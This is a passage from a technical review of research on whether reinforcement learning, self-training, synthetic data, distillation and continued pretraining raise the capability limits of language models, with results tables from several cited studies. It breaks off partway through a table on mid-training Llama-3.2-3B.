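| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 6% → 45% | 18% → 48% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 300 | 75% → 99% | 89% → 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0% → 48% | 0% → 50% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 100 | 55% → 98% | 63% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 5% → 31% | 7% → 32% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 300 | 19% → 87% | 53% → 97% |

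Gemma's result without mixed examples looks like an exception, because the model improved a great deal even though it had solved none of the 150 test problems in 64 tries each. According to the training logs, however, it had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 tries. Those few successes in 128,000 attempts were apparently enough to start learning. The disagreement between Yuan and colleagues and *Select and Improve* may also arise because one group's model occasionally found a full solution by chance and the other's never did.

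The second measurement was less useful. Some models were trained on only the first operation by itself and were trained on the second only in 300 mixed examples. They still failed almost every isolated test of the second operation, but reinforcement learning raised their single-try scores from below 1% to between 17% and 40%. Knowing each step in isolation was therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for success. The paper acknowledges that it has not shown that testing single steps predicts anything beyond what complete solutions predict.

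A model that goes from two-part to five-part chains in these experiments may have learned only to continue a familiar procedure for longer. Park, Kaur and Arora, in *How does RL induce skill composition?*, warn that researchers often confuse this with combining skills in a new way. In more natural mathematics, *OMEGA* (2025) found that models often scored above 69% on each of two skills after reinforcement learning on both but mostly failed when a problem required them together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) recommends that developers train on combined tasks, because this improves the separate skills more readily than training on the separate skills improves performance on combined tasks.

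### Shortcuts that pretraining never showed

The models in these composition experiments had already been through ordinary pretraining, which might have included similar combinations. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, raise this objection to the work of Yuan and colleagues and avoid it by training a model from scratch on only an artificial language. The language has 20 letters. Each letter can expand into one of up to three longer strings, and any such string can contract back to its letter. The pretraining data consisted of long chains of single expansions and contractions.

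In post-training, the model had to reduce a long string to a single letter within 256 tokens. The reward depended only on the final letter and the format. The easiest level allowed enough room to contract one step at a time. Each later level needed one more step than the previous level, so the model could solve it only by skipping steps. The base model had 1,024 tries at each of 16 problems per level:

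| Level | Steps over the limit | Solved by the base model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 62.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 18.75% |
| 3 | 2 | 6.25% |
| 4 | 3 | 0% |
| 5 | 4 | 0% |

After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems at the two hardest levels within 16 tries, even though its training problems had stopped at level 3. The researchers knew every rule, so they could trace how it did this. At first, successful answers used ordinary contractions. After about 5,000 training iterations, the model began to merge successive steps. For example, if "ae" contracts to "c" and "bc" contracts to "a", it would replace "bae" with "a" directly. By about iteration 12,500, merged steps outnumbered ordinary ones. Later the model also learned to do two unrelated contractions at once. It reused most of its shortcuts across problems, so they were more than lucky guesses.

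A simpler method, which keeps the model's successful answers and trains on them as supervised examples, improved faster at first but soon stopped. It produced plenty of shortcuts, but many were invalid. The researchers explain the difference with a short calculation. Suppose a group of G answers contains n successes, and that some habit appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. GRPO encourages the habit if

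k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)

is positive and discourages it if negative. Take four answers, two right and two wrong, with an invalid step in one right answer and both wrong ones. The result is 1/2 − 1 = −1/2, so GRPO makes the invalid step less likely. The supervised method never looks at the failures, and it copies the invalid step along with the rest of the successful answer.

All of this still depended on pretraining. When contractions were less common in the pretraining data, the model never reliably developed shortcuts. Raising the number of contractions without letting them follow one another as often did not help much. The model needed to train on reductions that ran through several steps, even though it was never shown how to compress those steps.

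The zero scores result from the token limit. With more tokens, the base model might have solved the same problems one step at a time. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that reinforcement learning can build a procedure that the pretraining data did not contain, but not that it can solve problems beyond the reach of every procedure the model already had. The first finding still counts against a strict version of the selection argument, under which the shortcuts should already have been in the base model.

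Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on simplifying logic circuits. They gave the logic gates meaningless names and taught the model to remove one gate at a time. They then tested it on four levels of circuits that were too long to simplify this way within the token limit. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 within 16 tries. Before reinforcement learning, it had rarely solved any of them in 1,024 tries. The tuned model applied one simplification that training had never required, but that was closely related to what training had rewarded, to seven of nine suitable circuits. It never used another simplification, which had a different structure, in 11 opportunities.

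### How much pretraining has to supply

Zhang and colleagues tried to find the boundary between sharpening and real gains by controlling problem difficulty. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of generated arithmetic word problems, each needing two to ten operations. They then applied reinforcement learning to problems from different ranges of difficulty and counted an answer as correct only if every step was right, which rules out lucky guesses.

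On problems with two to ten operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved only occasionally, raised pass@128 both on those problems and on ones with 15 to 20, where the base model almost always failed, with gains of up to 42%. Training data that was much too easy or much too hard worked less well. If this pattern holds for real models, it would explain why Yue and colleagues saw little expansion on standard mathematics and programming tests, since pretraining covers those subjects thoroughly.

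A second experiment changed the setting of the problems instead of their length. The same arithmetic can describe animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. The researchers pretrained models on problems of every length in one setting but only the simplest, two-operation problems in the other. They then applied reinforcement learning using both settings equally. If the second setting made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, the model failed to transfer its skill to that setting. At 1%, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations.

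One percent of a 10-billion-token corpus is about 100 million tokens, and most specialised subjects take up far less than 1% of the web. The experiment can't show whether the requirement is a share of the data or an absolute amount, which matters a great deal for large models.

The researchers also compared reinforcement learning with continued pretraining on the same range of problems, under a fixed compute budget. A mixture of the two beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Mixtures with mostly continued pretraining worked best on problems just beyond the original range, while those with mostly reinforcement learning worked best on problems far beyond it. Rewarding correct steps as well as correct answers added another 4% to 5% to single-try scores on the harder problems.

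### Reinforcement learning on early checkpoints

Developers normally apply reinforcement learning last, after supervised fine-tuning. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) studied how the result depends on that order. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them from mathematical sources, and saved intermediate checkpoints. They then trained each checkpoint in three separate ways: with reinforcement learning alone, with supervised fine-tuning alone, and with supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

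After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, direct reinforcement learning raised the single-try score on grade-school mathematics from about 2% to 18%. From 10 billion tokens of pretraining onward, it matched the usual two-stage method without using worked solutions. With less pretraining, some runs failed or succeeded depending only on the random seed.

Reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly to a base checkpoint, but when applied after supervised fine-tuning, it raised pass@1 and slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the sharpening seen in other studies comes largely from the supervised stage before reinforcement learning, not from reinforcement learning itself.

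The final scores suggest a more modest reading, because direct training and the standard method ended at about the same pass@32. Direct training widened the model's reach only in comparison with a weak starting point. In the standard method, supervised fine-tuning had already raised pass@32 a lot, which left less for reinforcement learning to add. Thirty-two tries is also a small number, given that some of Yue and colleagues' base models needed hundreds to catch up. The results in *Primitives and Paths* fit this reading, because reinforcement learning there widened reach after supervised fine-tuning when the supervised examples had left many problems unsolved. The gain from reinforcement learning seems to depend more on how much the earlier stage has taught the model than on which kind of training that stage was.

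Supervised fine-tuning alone also beat direct reinforcement learning at pass@8 and pass@32 when it used about 23 different worked solutions per problem instead of one. However, it lowered scores on six tests unrelated to mathematics by 4 to 8 points on average, while reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged.

On competition mathematics, direct reinforcement learning did worse than the two-stage method at every checkpoint. The researchers tried two remedies, each requiring a new pretraining run. Increasing the model to 4 billion parameters raised scores before and after tuning, but the improvement from tuning was no larger. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical text to the 1-billion-parameter model's pretraining made the improvement from tuning much larger. In a separate test on the easier problems, sampling more answers per problem during reinforcement learning changed the speed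 of training but hardly affected the final result.

### From small tasks to large models

In all of these experiments, what reinforcement learning achieved depended on the model it started from, and it achieved nothing when that model never succeeded. The experiments also count against the idea that tuning can only choose among finished solutions. In the rewriting task, the model built procedures that were absent from a fully known training set. The experiments do not settle how much the base model needs to begin with. In one, a few successes in 128,000 attempts were enough, while in another, a skill that made up 0.1% of the pretraining data was too rare to use.

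A small experiment can refute the claim that tuning never creates a new procedure, because one clear case is enough, whatever the size of the model. Small experiments are much worse at showing how often tuning does this in a commercial model or how large the effect is. For example, doubling the pretraining data removes about 38% of the data-related part of the loss in chess, but only about 18% under the Chinchilla law for language. So the best division of compute between pretraining and tuning would almost certainly be different for a language model, even if the general relationship is the same.

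The tasks are also unusually well defined. Each has a small set of rules, a program that checks the answer perfectly, and often only one right solution. Real tasks, such as repairing a large program, involve hundreds of skills that nobody has listed, and their checks are incomplete. Larger scale could change the results in either direction. A model trained on trillions of tokens has far more skills for reinforcement learning to combine, which should make new combinations easier to find. But it has also seen far more finished solutions, so more of what tuning does may be sharpening.

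## Whether synthetic data and continued pretraining lift the limit

A developer who runs out of tuning data can generate more with the model being trained or a stronger one. Training a model on its own text seems unlikely to raise its ceiling, since the text should contain nothing the model does not already know.

The exact form of this objection is a theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality. Let W be some facts about the world, M a trained model and T a body of text sampled from it. If T depends on W only through M, then

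I(W; T) ≤ I(W; M)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The same limit applies to a new model that learns only from T, so it can't contain more information about W than M does.

In practice, the condition often fails. If a developer tests the answers with a program and keeps only those that pass, the remaining text also depends on the test results, which did not come from M. A calculator, a search engine, a stronger model or new documents can also add outside information.

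The inequality also does not account for the amount of computation needed. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which learned each game from its rules, without examples of human play. The rules and the learning algorithm are short, so by the classical measures the trained network contains almost no information, yet it plays better than any human. A learner with unlimited computing power could derive perfect play from the rules, but a real learner has to discover the strategies. The paper therefore defines epiplexity as the amount of structure that a learner with limited computation can extract from data. A rough estimate is the area between the training-loss curve and its final level. Computation can increase epiplexity, but a high value does not guarantee that the structure will help with any particular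 task.

The data-processing inequality is a much stronger objection to a model learning facts from text it wrote itself than to it learning skills that way. A model can in principle work out the best move in a chess position from the rules, but it can't compute an obscure novelist's birthplace from text that never mentions it.

### One round of self-training

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a model can gain from its own judgment alone. In their procedure, a base model writes 128 answers to each problem and then judges every answer. The developer keeps the answers that the model accepts and fine-tunes it on them. The possible gain from one round is the generation-verification gap:

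gap = accuracy of the accepted answers − accuracy of all the answers

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and accepts 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Out of every 100 answers, it keeps 54 right ones and 16 wrong ones. The accepted answers are 77% right, so the gap between them and the full set is 17 points.

If the model's errors of judgment are random and stay equally frequent, a second round raises accuracy to 88% and a third to 94%. But if the model accepts the same wrong answers every time, the second round removes none of them and accuracy stays at 77%.

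The measured results were closer to the second case. Song and colleagues ran the loop on grade-school mathematics with Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every model size. Pass@k rose for small k but fell for large k, as it often does under reinforcement learning. Song and colleagues suggest that the models failed to recognise some rare correct answers and settled on wrong ones. In the two smaller models, part of the first-round improvement came only from putting answers in the required format.

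The gap also varied greatly between tasks. For three Qwen-2 models, the results on trivia questions and on small Sudoku puzzles, with four rows and four columns, were:

| Model size | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap, in points | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

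Self-training barely helps with trivia, because a model that doesn't know a fact usually can't recognise it either. Checking a Sudoku grid is much easier than filling one in, but only the largest model could check grids well enough to benefit from self-training.

Pretraining affects how much a model can gain from its own judgment. With a reliable way of judging answers, this gain grew steadily with pretraining compute when measured as a share of the remaining room for improvement. Some small models, including Llama-2 7B, did not gain under almost any method of judging, even though they solved some of the problems.

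*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) explains how a model can improve without outside information. A model can easily calculate the probability it gives to an answer, but finding its most probable answer may require an impractically long search. If its more probable answers also tend to be better, the model contains knowledge that ordinary sampling doesn't bring out. The paper's simplest remedy is to sample many answers, keep the one with the highest probability and fine-tune on the results. The search then happens once, during training, instead of every time someone asks a question.

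This is the same idea as power sampling, and it also fails when the model's most probable answer is wrong. Huang and colleagues prove that the fine-tuning method works when the base model has enough coverage, and that reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can in theory work with less coverage.

### How many rounds help

Checking a model's solutions against known answers doesn't guarantee lasting improvement. STaR and ReST-EM have a model write solutions, then fine-tune it on those that reach the correct answer. *Better, Faster* (2026) ran both methods for five rounds on medical exam questions with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Accuracy rose at first and then declined, possibly because the model overfitted to easy questions, which supply most of the correct solutions. With the paper's own method, which collects more solutions to hard questions, accuracy kept rising for all five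 rounds, but the gains shrank.

*A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) derives both the continued improvement and the eventual plateau from one feedback loop. A better model produces more answers that pass the check, so the next round has more training data. But this gain shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%. Going from 10% to 20% correct doubles the supply of accepted answers, while going from 90% to 95% adds only about 6%. The paper also proves that starting with easy problems and moving on to harder ones can do better than training on a fixed mixture, under conditions on the initial model, task difficulty and number of samples.

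In self-play, the model also writes the problems, so it isn't limited to a fixed set, but its gains still level off. *π-Play* (2026) reports that most of its gains came in the first round and that rounds after the second added little or nothing. *R-Diverse* (2026) attributes much of this plateau to problems that only seem varied. A problem generator may avoid repeating itself within a batch but return to the same kinds of problem in later rounds, or it may produce differently worded problems that all require the same skill. According to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), training dynamics alone can cause a decline, even without a faulty reward.

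*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest run of improvement among these experiments. One copy of a model writes difficult tasks, a second copy attempts them, and a reward model scores the attempts. J-Zero was still improving after ten rounds, while two earlier self-play methods began to get worse after two. Chu and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to retraining the reward model in every round.

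Retraining the reward model requires pairs of answers whose ranking can be predicted without using the reward model. In one kind of pair, the method assumes that the copy trained to solve tasks, the solver, gives a better answer than the copy trained to write them. In the other, the solver answers a task in parts, and the method assumes that the combined result is better than the solver's single attempt at the whole task. These comparisons can teach the reward model to recognise answers slightly better than the solver normally produces.

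J-Zero's "zero data" label needs qualifying because its reward model began as Skywork-Reward-V2, which other researchers had already trained on preference data. The loop therefore started with outside information about what makes an answer good. Ten rounds can't show that the gains will continue indefinitely. The assumed order within each pair will also sometimes be wrong.

### Self-play with tests and a teacher

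Software offers a stronger check, because a program can run the code. *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained one copy of Qwen3-Coder-30B to insert bugs into working programs and another, the student, to repair them. A bug counts only if it makes previously passing tests fail. A repair earns a reward if those tests pass again and the other tests still pass.

The student attempted each bug four times. In 47 of the 63 groups of attempts all four failed, and in another three all four succeeded, so 79% of the groups initially gave no training signal for reinforcement learning. Given four attempts at each of the 47 failed cases, a teacher model, Qwen3.6-35B, repaired 17 at least once. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned the student on the teacher's successful repairs of bugs that the student had never fixed. They then used reinforcement learning on the bugs that the student could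 now fix some of the time.

On SWE-bench Pro, a set of realistic programming tasks, the student began at 27.7%. After three rounds, it scored 29.1% with self-play alone and 31.7% with the full method, while the teacher scored 38.5%. The outside help raised the student's score but did not remove the plateau. When Liang and colleagues trained until scores on a separate set of tasks stopped improving, the student reached 32.0% with 101 source tasks and 33.3% with 1,000. On TerminalBench, a test of command-line work, the larger set led to a lower final score (16.1%) than the smaller one (17.5%).

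### Model collapse

Repeated training on unfiltered model text can also make a model worse. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) called this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a series of models, each on text written by the one before. The later models lost the rare parts of the original distribution, and their text eventually degenerated.

Rare material disappears because of sampling. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 1,000 sentences that a model writes. A sample of 1,000 sentences has a 37% chance of missing it, and a new model trained only on that sample cannot recover it. These losses accumulate over many generations of models.

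The result depends heavily on whether each new dataset replaces the old one. Consider a "model" that only estimates the average of a normal distribution from n samples. Its first estimate has an error variance of σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of the data. If each generation learns only from n samples drawn from the previous model, every generation adds another σ²/n:

error after k generations = k · σ²/n

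If the developer instead keeps the real data and every earlier synthetic batch, the new batch makes up only 1/k of the data in generation k. It therefore adds only 1/k² as much error:

error after k generations = (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²) · σ²/n

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, about 1.64. After 100 generations, the error is 100 times the original under replacement and 1.63 times the original under accumulation. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) proves the same kind of contrast for linear regression and finds it in experiments with language models.

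A developer who keeps the original data therefore has little reason to fear this kind of collapse. But the error in this example never falls below its starting value, and improvement requires something more, such as a check that removes wrong answers. Song and colleagues also cite evidence that a reliable verifier can prevent collapse. Filtering can reduce variety, however, because it removes any rare correct answers that the verifier rejects.

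### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, avoids the data-processing objection because the teacher may know things the student doesn't. Early results were still disappointing. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human judges at first rated the models' outputs as competitive with ChatGPT's, but automatic tests showed little or no improvement on tasks the imitation data covered poorly. The models had learned ChatGPT's confident style better than its factual knowledge, and the paper recommended building better base models instead.

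DeepSeek's report on R1 in 2025 gave a much more favourable picture. Its researchers ran reinforcement learning directly on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model for more than 10,000 steps. They also fine-tuned the same base model on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. Zitong Yang's thesis supplies a third comparison, s1-32B, which started from the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 and used only 1,000 reasoning examples from a Gemini model. The scores, in percent, were:

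| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, direct reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |
| s1-32B, 1,000 examples | 50.0 | 92.6 | 59.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, distilled from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |

Direct reinforcement learning plateaued far below what a network of this size could learn to do, so the plateau reflected the method or the available solutions more than the model's capacity. Distillation closed 86% of the gap between Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and R1 on AIME but only 58% on the science questions, which depend more on factual knowledge.

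The two findings are compatible because the training data differed. A short chatbot answer shows a student what to write but little about how the teacher reached it. R1's examples include long worked reasoning, and the student can reuse the steps on new problems. Base models also improved between 2023 and 2025, so the newer student started out more capable.

The s1 result is the best evidence in the table that much of this ability was already in the base model. Yang points out that a model can't learn mathematics from 1,000 questions, and that around half the answers in the training set were wrong. The examples must mainly have taught the model to reason at length. Yang also argues that no amount of post-training can add a capability that pretraining did not supply. That does not follow from the experiment. It shows that 1,000 examples are enough for a large gain, but it doesn't show what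 800,000 can add. The claim also conflicts with the string-rewriting experiment, in which the model learned shortcuts through reinforcement learning that were absent from pretraining.

Distillation has the same transfer problem as other kinds of tuning. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned their student model on more than 6,500 teacher examples of software repair. The student's score rose from 27.7% to 30.8% on SWE-bench Pro but fell from 11.0% to 9.8% on TerminalBench.

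A student trained only to copy its teacher is unlikely to surpass it, so distillation tends to move the limit toward the teacher's level. Yang cites evidence that synthetic data from a teacher can be very efficient at first, but that the student's performance soon converges to the teacher's. Because the teacher itself usually required a larger pretraining run, distillation can raise the limit for one model without showing that fine-tuning could have replaced scaling.

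Adding a check can make the student's results depend less on the teacher's overall ability. In a separate test, Liang and colleagues used a teacher that was slightly weaker than the student but could repair some bugs that the student couldn't. Of the 688 tasks that all the models completed, the student solved 195 before training and 208 after, while the teacher solved 192. The trained student solved 25 tasks that neither original model had solved, though some of these successes could be luck, as in the repeated-sampling tests. Still, several teachers with different strengths could together set a higher limit than any one of them.

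### Teaching a model new facts

New documents also add information, but ordinary fine-tuning is a poor way to put it into a model. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on a mix of questions it could already answer and questions about facts it didn't know. The model learned the unfamiliar facts more slowly, and as it learned them, it gave more wrong answers about things it had known before.

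Plain next-token training can fail to teach a model the facts in a small collection. Yang cites evidence that a model may need to see a fact in a very large number of examples to learn it reliably. A model can also learn that A is B without being able to answer that B is A. The web covers a well-known subject in textbooks, lecture notes, forum discussions and code, while a company's internal manual may state each fact only once.

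EntiGraph, a method from the same thesis, is meant to supply the missing variety. It has a language model list the important people, places and ideas in a document, then repeatedly picks two or three of them and prompts the model to explain how they relate in that document. A textbook that mentions 100 concepts has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, so even a short source can yield a lot of varied text.

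Yang tested this on 265 articles and short books containing 1.3 million tokens. GPT-4 Turbo turned them into 455 million tokens, about 350 times as many. Yang then continued pretraining Llama 3 8B on the synthetic text, mixed with some general text to prevent forgetting. The test was 4,609 multiple-choice questions, which the model had to answer without seeing the documents:

| Model | Accuracy |
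|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 39.5% |
| GPT-4 | 51.3% |
| Llama 3 8B after EntiGraph training | 56.2% |
| Llama 3 8B with document search | 60.4% |
| EntiGraph-trained model with document search | 62.6% |

Accuracy rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of synthetic tokens from EntiGraph, up to 455 million. Training on the original documents alone made Llama 3 slightly worse, perhaps because the text was so narrow. Simple paraphrases helped, but their benefit grew much more slowly. EntiGraph training alone, which stores the knowledge in the weights, brought 80% of the improvement that searching the documents did, and search still helped after training.

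GPT-4 Turbo is a much stronger model than Llama 3 8B, so the gain could have come from distillation. To check, Yang generated another 334 million tokens with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model similar to Llama 3 8B. Accuracy was lower than with the GPT-4 Turbo text at every amount of text, but it rose at the same rate. The stronger model helped, but most of the growth seems to have come from restating the documents in many ways. About half of 150 sentences sampled from the GPT-4 Turbo text were matters of interpretation, and the documents supported 94% of the rest.

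Restating the documents can help without adding facts. If one passage links A to B and another links B to C, a model may learn both links and still fail to connect A with C. EntiGraph writes the third link out. Yang represents this with a network of entities in which the source states each possible link with probability p. At every step, the method picks two entities at random and, if a chain of stated links joins them, adds the links from the first entity to every other one on the chain. After t steps, the share of links that the model knows is approximately

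p + C · [1 − Σ μ(k) · (1 − a_k)^t]

C depends on how many pairs of entities a chain can connect. In the sum, μ(k) is the share of pairs in group k, and a_k is the chance that one step completes a pair in that group. Knowledge grows quickly at first, then roughly with the logarithm of t, and levels off at p + C. Even unlimited rewriting can't connect entities that no chain in the documents joins. The measured accuracy fits the formula well, but it had not reached the plateau by 455 million tokens.

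### Pretraining on self-written documents

EntiGraph taught a model about a particular set of documents. A later chapter of Yang's thesis examines whether text a model writes itself can improve pretraining in general, without help from a stronger model. The method, synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, starts by pretraining a model on a fixed collection of documents. It then finds pairs of related documents in the collection, such as a research paper and a program based on it, and trains the model to write one document of each pair from the other. The model uses the whole collection to write new documents this way, and a new model is pretrained from scratch on the real and synthetic documents together.

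Yang compared this method with repeating the same real documents, using equal compute. An "oracle" model that could read far more unique text showed how much improvement was possible. Average accuracy on six question-answering tests was:

| Model size | Training tokens | Unique real tokens | Repeating real text | With synthetic text | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 200 billion | 10 billion | 47.7% | 50.0% | 53.2% |
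| 3 billion | 1 trillion | 50 billion | 55.4% | 56.2% | 57.1% |
| 6 billion | 1 trillion | 50 billion | 58.3% | 59.6% | 60.6% |

Synthetic documents recovered between 42% and 58% of the oracle's advantage. They went beyond paraphrasing their sources. For example, the model used a guide to San Diego coffee houses to write an essay on espresso machines and a comparison with New York's coffee culture. Ordinary pretraining treats documents separately, so it misses some of the connections between them. The synthetic text makes these connections available.

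The gains were modest, and they came from training a new model rather than tuning a finished one. If they hold at larger scales, self-written text would extend the data supply for pretraining as well as for tuning, so it would help developers who train larger models as much as those who keep tuning the same one.

### Diminishing returns from a heavily trained model

Continued pretraining avoids the cost of starting again, but the base model's history affects how fast it learns. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, first pretrained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on web text. They then continued training on code or mathematics, or enlarged the models and continued on web text. More than 450 runs led to this law for the final loss:

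L = A · D₁^(−α₁) · D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ · log D₁) + E

D₁ is the number of tokens in the first stage and D₂ the number in the second. The other symbols are positive constants. Longer pretraining lowers the loss at the start of the second stage, through D₁^(−α₁). But it also weakens the effect of new data, because α₃ · log D₁ reduces the size of the exponent on D₂.

For example, suppose α₂ is 0.40 and α₃ is 0.01. After 10 billion tokens of pretraining, the exponent is −0.17, and ten times as much second-stage data removes 32% of the reducible loss. After 1 trillion tokens, the exponent is −0.12, and the same increase removes 25%.

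Taken literally, the law also predicts that the curves for all values of D₁ meet where log D₂ equals α₁/α₃, and that beyond that point a model with less pretraining would do better. Liew and Kato looked for this reversal by training a very small model on an extremely large number of tokens, but random variation was too large for a clear answer. They expect the law to break down long before the exponent reaches zero.

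The evidence for slower learning is stronger than the evidence for a reversal. In every setting tested, the law predicted held-out runs better than three alternative formulas that left out the interaction between the stages. On mathematics, its typical error was a little over half that of the next best formula. Heavily pretrained models had larger gradients in the second stage, which suggests that they were harder to optimise, but the experiments did not establish a cause. The result agrees with the ossification that Hernandez and colleagues saw in small models and with the fragility that Springer and colleagues found under fine-tuning.

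A developer who controls pretraining can avoid some of this difficulty by mixing a small share of the specialist text into pretraining and then fine-tuning on the same text. This can work better than saving it all for fine-tuning. In tests with 1-billion-parameter models on chemistry, symbolic music and mathematical proofs, the early mixture lowered the final loss by 0.8% to 2.0% and reduced forgetting. The general text seems to protect against overfitting, since repeating the specialist text more than 30 times during pretraining did little harm, while fine-tuning on it alone led to overfitting after about five passes. On mathematical proofs, the 1-billion-parameter model outperformed a 3-billion-parameter model trained on the specialist text only during fine-tuning.

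These gains depend on how unusual the text is. They were largest for music notation, which looks little like web text, and smallest for chemistry. Anyone who starts from a finished base model, or who receives the documents after pretraining ends, also can't use this approach.

### When tuning becomes pretraining

No exact number of tokens separates fine-tuning from continued pretraining. Liew and Kato use "continued pretraining" only for training on large datasets, typically billions of tokens, and describe instruction tuning as using millions or fewer. The DeepSeek distillation and the EntiGraph experiment show why the number of tokens alone is a poor test. Both used next-token prediction on far fewer tokens than the original pretraining, but the DeepSeek distillation taught a way of reasoning, while EntiGraph taught the contents of a collection of texts.

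Whether the model's size stays fixed matters more for the ceiling. Liew and Kato extend their law to models of different sizes by adding a term B/N^β, where N is the number of parameters. As in the Chinchilla law, this term gives a model of fixed size a minimum loss that more text cannot reduce. New documents can change the data limit and a better training method can change the method limit, but neither changes the capacity limit.

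Adding layers or widening the network increases the parameter count, N, so the developer is scaling the model even if it keeps the old weights. Those weights are not always an advantage. Liew and Kato doubled a model from 0.5 to 1 billion parameters and compared it with a 1-billion-parameter model trained from scratch. The enlarged model did better when training after the enlargement was short, but the model trained from scratch overtook it with enough further training.

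## What model families and successive releases show

Released models, which are far larger than the ones researchers can pretrain for an experiment, allow two further comparisons. Researchers have applied the same tuning to base models from different developers. Since November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have also published the pretraining loss of successive models, so outsiders can compare it with what the finished products could do. In both comparisons, several things vary at once.

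### Qwen and Llama under the same training

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, trained two base models of about 3 billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, to play Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers with the four arithmetic operations to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores and had the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate from about step 30. Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%.

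The researchers suspected that the models differed in their reasoning habits. They used another language model to count four habits in the answers: checking a result, abandoning a failing approach (backtracking), setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen did all four much more often than Llama. Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model, did them more often than the small Llama but still rarely backtracked.

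To test the idea, Gandhi and colleagues "primed" the small Llama before reinforcement learning by fine-tuning it on Countdown examples that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display chosen habits. After priming with examples that included backtracking, Llama improved about as much as Qwen under the same reinforcement learning. Examples with an empty chain of thought, or one full of placeholder tokens, left its accuracy at 30% to 35%, so room for longer answers was not enough. Surprisingly, examples with incorrect solutions worked as well as those with correct ones, provided they showed the right habits.

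Backtracking probably helps so much in this game because it lets a model do repeated sampling within one answer, and checking a sum is easy. If a single guess is right 5% of the time and guesses are independent, a model that checks each guess and tries again, up to 20 guesses in all, succeeds 64% of the time. Reinforcement learning can then strengthen this habit because it appears in successful answers. In the runs primed with all four habits, training strengthened checking and backtracking and weakened the other two.

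Someone who saw only the first Llama run could have mistaken 30% for the model's ceiling. A small amount of supervised data raised it, and some of that data contained wrong solutions, which can't have taught Llama the answers. But the evidence comes from only one game and two small models, and the priming examples came from a much stronger model and were about the same game. Gandhi and colleagues partly answered the last objection by continuing Llama's pretraining on mathematical web text, filtered to contain more of the four habits. Llama again matched Qwen's improvement.

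### Repairing a weak base model

Countdown requires hardly any knowledge, so a few habits may improve results more there than in most subjects. In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) made the same comparison in mathematics, using GRPO on about 8,000 problems. Qwen2.5-3B improved on every test, from easy to hard. Llama-3.2-3B improved only slightly on most and got worse on grade-school problems. It typically wrote a final answer immediately and then repeated itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit.

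The researchers then gave Llama 20 billion tokens of extra training before reinforcement learning. They call this stage mid-training; it is a form of continued pretraining. They varied the text and compared the results after reinforcement learning:

| Text used in the extra training | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| FineMath-4plus, a collection of mathematical web pages | Slight improvement; Llama still repeated itself |
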